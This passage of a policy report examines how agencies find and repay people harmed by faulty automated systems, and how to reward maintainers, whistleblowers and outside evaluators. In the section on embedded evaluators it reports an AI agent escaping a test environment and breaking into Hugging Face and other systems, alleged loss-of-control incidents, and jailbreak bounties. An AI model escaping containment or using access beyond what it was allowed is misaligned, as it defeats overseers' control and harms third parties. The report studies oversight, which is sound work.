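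Even then, the Ministry of Justice had to find the people concerned. It wrote to some of them asking for information about their convictions, and 174 did not reply. A lawyer for the claimants said that many were too traumatised and mistrustful to deal with the letters. Officials may also have missed other people because records are incomplete.

By 31 January 2026 the three compensation schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, with no contribution yet from Fujitsu, and 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer. Fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30. The largest scheme stopped accepting new applications that day, as the Post Office had announced in *We apologise unreservedly*.

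Nobody knows when the question of individual blame will be settled. By May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest and hoped to send files to prosecutors in early 2028 if they could nearly double their team, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible date for the rest of the inquiry's findings, and described even that as unlikely.

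### A correction that took weeks

HMRC's Child Benefit scheme, described at the start, harmed thousands of eligible families, but HMRC corrected most of the damage quickly. The National Audit Office found that HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October 2025. By the end of the month, HMRC had stopped opening enquiries and begun checking payroll records for every case still open. By mid-November it had completed 76% of the enquiries that ultimately found claimants eligible, and by the end of December it had completed 93%.

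HMRC ran the payroll check on every open case, so some people got their money back without complaining. But the check could not clear self-employed people, who don't appear in payroll records. HMRC also paid compensation only to people who showed financial loss or distress.

HMRC also changed the scheme before restarting it in March 2026. It arranged to exclude residents of Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the parent had supposedly emigrated. It restarted with 50 new enquiries a week and checked the quality of every one.

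A formal threshold would have worked even faster. Suppose HMRC had agreed in advance to stop opening enquiries if the week's calls exceeded 10% of active enquiries. Calls reached 13% in the week beginning 29 September. HMRC had opened about 9,600 enquiries by the end of that week. Stopping there would have prevented about 14,200 suspensions, about 8,400 of them for eligible families if the overall rate of 59% also held for the later cases. The 10% threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and HMRC had expected calls to rise as the scheme grew. But with any agreed threshold, somebody would have looked at the calls earlier.

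### Why HMRC was quicker

The table gives the delay between a clear warning and a correction that reached people who had not complained. The dates are partly a matter of judgement, because most of these institutions had earlier warnings too.

| Case | Kind of system | Clear warning | General correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed averaging formula | First Carney ruling, March 2017 | Averaging ends, November 2019, with refunds from 2020 | At least 32 months |
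| MiDAS | Rule-based software | Class action, 2015 | Review of unappealed cases, August 2017 | About 2 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Harsh legal rule, plus a machine-learning model that chose some claims to check | Palmen memo, March 2017 | Flat payment announced, December 2020 | 45 months |
| Horizon | Accounting software | Clarke advice, July 2013 | Act quashing convictions, May 2024 | Nearly 11 years |
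| HMRC travel data | Data matching, with staff deciding | Surge in calls, October 2025 | Payroll check of all open cases, mid-November 2025 | About 4 weeks |

Several things made HMRC's errors easier to spot and correct. HMRC suspended thousands of payments within a few weeks, so complaints arrived together and journalists could see a pattern. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. It was obvious that the family had never emigrated, whereas Carney's objection to averaging required a legal argument. HMRC also already had a remedy, the payroll check its staff had used during the pilot.

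The biggest difference is probably what each institution stood to lose. HMRC could admit its mistake and keep the scheme, which it still expects to save £366 million over five years. Carney's rulings would have ended Robodebt if Australia's government had accepted them. Clarke's advice threatened convictions that the Post Office had already won.

That cost also grows with time. If a fault wrongly takes £100,000 a month, an agency that admits it after one month has to repay £100,000. After five years it has to repay £6 million, and its managers have to explain why they said nothing for so long. An official who discovers the fault in the fifth year has a stronger reason to hide it than one who discovers it in the first month. This is a good reason to act on early warnings, even weak ones.

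Five cases can't prove any of this, especially since the four slow ones became famous because they went so badly. Pressure from the press and Parliament also contributed a lot to HMRC's success. A fault that harmed a few hundred people spread over several years might have gone on much longer.

### Duties to look back

Few laws require an institution to find everyone else harmed by a known fault. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, the maker of a non-compliant system will have to correct, withdraw or disable it and inform deployers. Deployers will have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The Act does not require either of them to trace or repay people the system has already harmed. British social security law can even limit redress for past errors. When a senior tribunal or court finds that officials have misread the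 law, other claimants can generally recover only what they were owed from the date of that ruling.

After Robodebt, Australia concentrated on making sure officials hear about rulings. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of their most senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions with important legal conclusions, which would make it harder for agencies to lose cases without the public knowing. The government accepted all the report's recommendations, at least in principle.

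When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, only two could show an agency-wide approach to learning from the tribunal's decisions, and none had published one. The Ombudsman wants senior executives to receive quarterly reports on overturn rates, settlements and trends. It also suggests setting aside money for test cases, as the tax office does, so that a court can resolve a disputed point for everyone.

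In October 2024 the Department of Social Services announced that it would review a different group of debts using its own reading of the law, although a tribunal decision had cast doubt on that reading. The department may have been right, since tribunals also make mistakes. But if it disagrees with a ruling that affects many people, it should ask a court to settle the question and pause collection until the court decides.

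Reports on the appeals an agency loses would probably have helped with Robodebt, but would have done little for the Dutch parents, because the parents were the ones losing. An agency therefore also has to look at the harm caused by decisions that are upheld, for instance by asking why so many families owe sums they can never repay. Palmen and the Dutch Ombudsman both found the problem by looking at what had happened to people rather than at who had won.

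A stronger duty would require an agency that confirms a repeating fault to publish, within perhaps 60 days, either a plan for finding and repaying everyone affected or its reasons for not doing so. The main objection is cost. Spending £60 to review each of 100,000 cases in which someone may have lost £5 would be wasteful. But the agency could pay everyone £5 without any review, for £500,000 instead of £6 million, and accept that a few would receive money they weren't owed. Another objection is that past decisions should stay final. This matters much more in disputes between private parties, where a reversal takes money from someone who relied on the earlier result, than when a government agency has taken money it had no right to.

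### What carries over to AI

Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon would not have gone better with a more sophisticated model. Managers who ignore a tribunal ruling on a simple formula can just as easily ignore one on a neural network, and they would find it easier to dismiss a single bad result from the neural network as a fluke.

Look-backs are also technically harder with machine learning. Pike's agency can search its database for every match that lacks a national insurance number. But if a model gives too much weight to irregular earnings, no single rule identifies everyone affected. The agency would have to repair the model, rerun it on the facts it held at the time, and see whose score falls below 80. Reviewers should start with those people but also check a random sample of the rest, because the repaired model will make mistakes too. The agency can't do any of this unless it has kept its old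 inputs.

Uncorrected errors can also spread into the next model. In the earlier example, the agency stopped 1,000 claims, 200 of them honest, and appeals corrected 60. If the maintainers label the other 940 as fraud and train a new model on them, 140 of those labels, or about 15%, will be wrong. The new model may learn to flag people who resemble the honest claimants who didn't appeal. A look-back would repay past claimants and also protect future ones.

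Software companies sell the same model to many deployers, which makes it harder for any one deployer to notice a repeating fault. If 50 local councils use one fraud model and each reverses a single decision because of the same flaw, every council sees an isolated mistake. Only the company that maintains the model could see all 50 reversals, and only if the councils tell it why they made them.

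## How to reward maintainers and outsiders for finding harms

Suppose a maintainer at Nora Pike's agency notices that the software has been attaching payroll records to the wrong people's files. If she reports it, next month's release will slip while her colleagues investigate. A friend of hers may have written the matching rule. Her email will also be dated proof of what the agency knew, and a claimant's lawyer could use it in court. Fujitsu and Post Office staff feared this when they discussed a bug in Horizon. And when managers decide on promotions, they are more likely to remember the people who launched the model than someone who delayed the next one.

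She could repair the rule quietly instead. That would protect future claimants, but nobody would look for the people whose payments have already stopped.

### Why a bonus for releases crowds out investigation

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) model a worker who divides her effort among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If the tasks compete for her time and attention, rewarding the measured ones more strongly draws effort away from the others.

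For example, suppose a team of maintainers can spend extra days each month on releases or on investigating errors, and managers can count only the releases. The effort of spending *r* days on releases and *i* days on investigation costs the team the equivalent of £50 × (*r*² + *i*² + *ri*). Investigation earns no bonus, but the team cares about it enough to value each day at £600. The team adds days to each task until the cost of another day equals its value, so 100*r* + 50*i* equals the bonus per day of releases and 100*i* + 50*r* equals £600.

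| Bonus per day of release work | Days on releases | Days on investigation |
|---|---|---|
| £600 | 4 | 4 |
| £900 | 8 | 2 |
| £1,200 | 12 | 0 |

Doubling the bonus triples the work on releases and ends the investigation. A manager who sees only the number of releases would think the bonus had worked very well.

Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for release work. If we ignore the cost of making people's pay uncertain, it is *B*ᵣ − *s* × *B*ᵢ. *B*ᵣ is what an extra day of release work is worth to the employer, *B*ᵢ is what an extra day of investigation is worth, and *s* is how much investigation each extra day of release work displaces, which is half a day in the table. If a release day is worth £1,600 and an investigation day £2,000, the best bonus is £600. It would be £1,600 if release work displaced no investigation. If an investigation day is worth £3,200 or more, the agency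 shouldn't pay a release bonus.

Few agencies know what a day's investigation is worth. Many don't pay maintainers bonuses, but promoting people for launches probably has much the same effect as a bonus. An agency can weaken the reward for releases, make reporting faults less burdensome, or give the investigation to someone else.

### Reporting without blame

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

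The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over handling the reports in 1976. Its analysts remove identifying details, then publish warnings and a searchable database. The scheme has collected well over a million reports.

When a pilot reports a mistake, the FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately, and has no violation on record from the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

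There is some evidence from Denmark that protecting people who report errors brings in more reports. In 2001 its parliament guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment to air traffic controllers who filed reports. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). The law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection may explain only part of the increase. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer.

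The scheme may work less well for maintainers. A pilot who reports a confusing chart may be protecting himself, since he might be on the next plane to use it, but the maintainer of a benefits system will probably never lose her own rent money because of it. A regulator also can't promise her a promotion, and she has more to fear from her manager than from a regulator.

Software companies have their own version, the blameless post-mortem. After a failure, engineers write down what happened, why each person's actions made sense at the time, and what they will change. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) recommends this on the grounds that people hide problems when they expect punishment. Most of the evidence for the practice comes from engineers who like it. A post-mortem also needs an incident to start it, and a wrongful refusal doesn't set off an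 alarm the way a crashed website does. Pike's agency could hold one whenever a reviewer traces a reversed decision to a fault in the software.

AI has no equivalent of the NASA scheme yet. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The early history of the aviation scheme suggests that, if the bill passes, the body that receives the reports should not be the one that punishes companies.

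### A separate team, or a halt on releases

Holmström and Milgrom's model also supports giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Pike's agency could set up a small team that releases nothing and reward it for finding faults that someone else confirms. The team's members would lose nothing when a launch is delayed and would not be investigating their own work.

Such a team still depends on its employer. Twitter had one that studied the ethics of its machine learning. In May 2021 the team published evidence that the company's automatic photo-cropping tool favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and Twitter largely stopped using the tool. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dismissed most of the team in mass layoffs. Reporting to the board rather than to the head of product would make such a team harder to silence, but the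 company could still abolish it almost as easily.

The agency could instead give the builders a reason to care about errors. Google's engineers do this with an "error budget". If a team commits to answering 99.9% of requests, its service can fail on 0.1% of them. Once the service has used up that allowance, the team stops releasing new features until it is reliable again. Because the team wants to release features, it has a reason to find and repair faults.

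For benefit decisions, the agency would need to measure errors by re-examining decisions. Suppose a second team redecides 200 randomly chosen stops each month, and the agency halts releases if more than 20 were wrong. In the earlier example, a fifth of the stops were wrong, so the team would expect to find 40 errors and almost certainly trigger the halt. If only 5% were wrong, chance alone would trigger it in about one month in 900.

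The evidence for error budgets again comes mostly from engineers' experience, and engineers use these budgets for failures that computers count automatically. If people do the counting, the builders will press them to count only glaring mistakes, as the US veterans' board did. The halt also leaves the current software running, so Pike's agency would have to exempt repairs from it and separately suspend stops based on the faulty match.

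### Protection for whistleblowers

If managers ignore a fault, the maintainer may have to report it outside the agency. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the law gave him little protection. Whistleblower laws usually cover people who report lawbreaking, and many risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal.

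Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated to the firing. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with similar concerns may keep quiet either way.

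The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

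The bill might well not help a maintainer who reported the fault in Pike's case. A rule that matches surnames and birthdays may not count as AI, a benefits office isn't an AI company, and a court might not regard several dozen families being left without rent money as a danger to public safety. The maintainer would then have to rely on more general laws.

Protection makes speaking up less risky but doesn't reward it. Some US laws also pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where such payments are widely available, and 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but this is fairly good evidence that payment encourages employees to report fraud. When an agency has underpaid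 people, however, it owes money and the government has nothing to recover, so rewards would need their own budget.

### Bounties for bias and other flaws

A bounty pays outsiders for faults they find. Twitter held the first large contest for algorithmic bias in the summer of 2021, after its own team criticised its photo-cropping tool. It published the code and offered five prizes worth $7,000 in total. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the top prize of $3,500. He generated slightly altered versions of the same faces and found that the model favoured those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants showed that it tended to crop out people with white or grey hair and favoured English text over Arabic.

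These results were good value for $7,000. Twitter's team had tested for bias by race and gender, and the entrants thought of age, weight and language. But the company had already largely abandoned the tool, so it risked little by inviting criticism, and it never repeated the contest.

Later programmes paid much more, mostly for different faults.

| Programme | What it paid for | Payments | Result |
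|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Harms from a photo-cropping model | $7,000 in five prizes | New evidence of bias by age, weight and language |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Ways round a safety filter, known as jailbreaks | $55,000 to four people | 339 people tried for about 3,700 hours, and four passed every level |
| OpenAI, from March 2025 | Security flaws, but not jailbreaks | Up to $100,000 each | Mostly unpublished |
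| Google, from October 2025 | Security flaws and abuse of AI products | Up to $30,000 each | Google had already paid over $430,000 for AI flaws in two years |

Anthropic's payments averaged about $15 per hour of testing, and 335 of the 339 people earned nothing. A company can therefore buy a lot of testing cheaply, at least while people enjoy the challenge.

Companies pay the most for finding faults that could hurt them, such as those that let someone steal data. They have less reason to pay someone for showing that they turned down the wrong applicants. Outsiders also need enough access to find faults. Twitter's entrants had the code, but Pike's agency can't let strangers browse its claims. It could instead let them submit invented claims to a copy of the system, and somebody who tried two people with the same surname and birthday would soon find the fault.

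The agency could also pay people like Pike. Her appeal recovers only her own money, even though it reveals a fault that affects 63 people who never appealed successfully. Paying £500 to any claimant whose appeal uncovers a repeating fault would give people with small losses a reason to persist, and would add less than £8 per person to the cost of that look-back.

### Disclosing flaws without being sued

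Outside researchers often study companies' systems without being invited. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had collected data without permission. Researchers also used to worry about the US law against computer hacking. A federal court ruled in 2020 that people who create fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination don't commit a crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. But a company can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

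Computer security has long used coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, normally allows 90 days. It reported that the average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Other things also changed in those years, so the deadline may not explain the drop, but it does make delay embarrassing for the company.

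*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this to AI flaws of every kind, including bias. It calls for a standard report form, a promise from companies not to punish researchers who follow reasonable rules, and a central body that passes each report to every company it might concern. If 50 councils used the same faulty fraud model, one report to that body could reach all of them.

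The main difficulty with disclosure deadlines is that some AI flaws can't be fixed quickly. A maintainer can correct a matching rule in days, but retraining a model may take months and create new errors. Publishing a working jailbreak after 90 days could help people misuse the model. Revealing that an agency confuses claimants with strangers carries much less risk, so a short deadline would suit that kind of error.

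### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies. These researchers study whether AI models are dangerous or deceptive, not whether somebody wrongly lost a benefit. But like any outside investigator, they need evidence held by the company they are examining.

The arrangements followed a summer of alarming incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and other systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according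 to people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

The terms they settled on differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who decides to publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
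| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR | Narrowly defined details, though METR can publicly question each redaction |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve | Anything, by refusing approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
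| METR, at OpenAI | One very large training run | METR | Confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour, for six weeks | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on models OpenAI hasn't released |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information |

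Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto their findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine.

OpenAI can also ask any of its four assessors to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. When it listed its principles in September, the company had asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could use, but much harder to justify for a finding that the company broke its own safety rules.

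thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

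Transluce's restriction looks more serious. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and if they find that it deceives people, the public won't hear about it from Transluce. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. That is valuable because the committee has the power to act on them, but it also has to be willing to.

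### What deep access has found so far

The best evidence for giving outsiders deep access comes from a separate METR project at Anthropic that began before the new arrangement. METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. After comparing the company's public risk report with the private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning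 threshold.

An outsider with only the public report could not have found any of this, and readers can't check much of it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason for some of the redactions, though only METR and Anthropic can judge how many. METR has the right to describe what is missing, which makes the arrangement much more useful than a report with undisclosed gaps.

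OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, complains mainly in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company often approves the assessors' staff and chooses whom they can interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

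Access to employees matters because a document search finds only what someone thought to look for. Pike's maintainer might mention the matching rule over lunch, but she is unlikely to if her employer has to approve the conversation first. OpenAI's staff may be especially cautious because the company recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, apparently over how they shared information with outsiders. All three have criticised the new terms.

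Time is another constraint. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered much less reliable than people. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. If the allegation is right, the researchers examined very little of the problem.

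METR and Transluce don't take payment for this work, so they don't have a medical review company's motive to please a client and win the next contract. But they need access, which Anthropic and OpenAI control, and an evaluator that embarrasses the company it examines might not be invited back. A regulator could reduce this pressure to please the company by choosing the evaluators itself and guaranteeing them a minimum period inside.

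### When people game the rewards

When an organisation pays for reports of faults, people will also report things that only look like faults. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the free data-transfer software curl, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 after receiving a large number of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. In mid-2025 he had estimated that only about 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. At that rate, a maintainer who needs an hour to reject each false report would spend 19 hours on them for every real one. A small deposit, refunded for any report made in good faith, would deter people who send in hundreds. Claimants should not have to pay it, since many of them have just lost their income.

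Finders may also split one fault into many reports. In the earlier look-back, a single matching rule had wrongly stopped 90 people's payments. If the agency paid £500 per report, a finder could file 90 reports and collect £45,000. If it paid £500 per cause, the finder would have no reason to look for the other 89 people. A reward of £500 for the cause plus £20 for each person harmed would total £2,300 and encourage a thorough search.

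The worst risk is that maintainers might plant faults to collect the reward for finding them. Suppose a maintainer would earn £2,000 for reporting a fault she had planted. If colleagues would trace it to her 5% of the time, and she would then lose her job at a cost of £30,000, her expected loss is £1,500, which is less than the reward. The agency can refuse to reward anyone for faults in work they wrote or approved, but she could get a friend in another team to report the fault and share the money. It is probably safer to pay internal investigators a good salary, judge them on the quality of their work over a year, and keep payments per fault for people who can't change the system.

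### Who answers to the people harmed

Reporting without blame can look very unfair to Pike. She went without rent money because of someone's mistake, and the agency promises not to punish the person who made it.

An agency can protect its staff from punishment and still owe Pike everything it took from her, because her claim is against the agency. Secrecy is a greater danger than this protection, because claimants may never learn of a fault that would prove their case if the agency treats every internal report as confidential. The agency should therefore keep the reporter's name private, but disclose the fault and tell everyone affected.

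Managers will resist this if disclosing a fault costs the agency more than hiding it. Suppose the agency would owe £60,000 in arrears and compensation if it admitted a fault, and there is a 30% chance that outsiders would discover the fault anyway. If the agency would owe the same amount either way, hiding the fault costs it £18,000 on average. For disclosure to be cheaper, the law would have to make the agency owe more than £200,000 when a hidden fault is discovered.

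The promise to staff also needs limits. It should cover a maintainer who wrote a bad rule and reported it, but not a manager who read the report and kept the system running, or an official who misled an investigator, as happened with Robodebt. The aviation scheme similarly refuses immunity for deliberate acts. A careless maintainer may sometimes get off too lightly, but if she had expected punishment, she might never have reported the rule, and Pike's agency would still be stopping other people's payments because of it.
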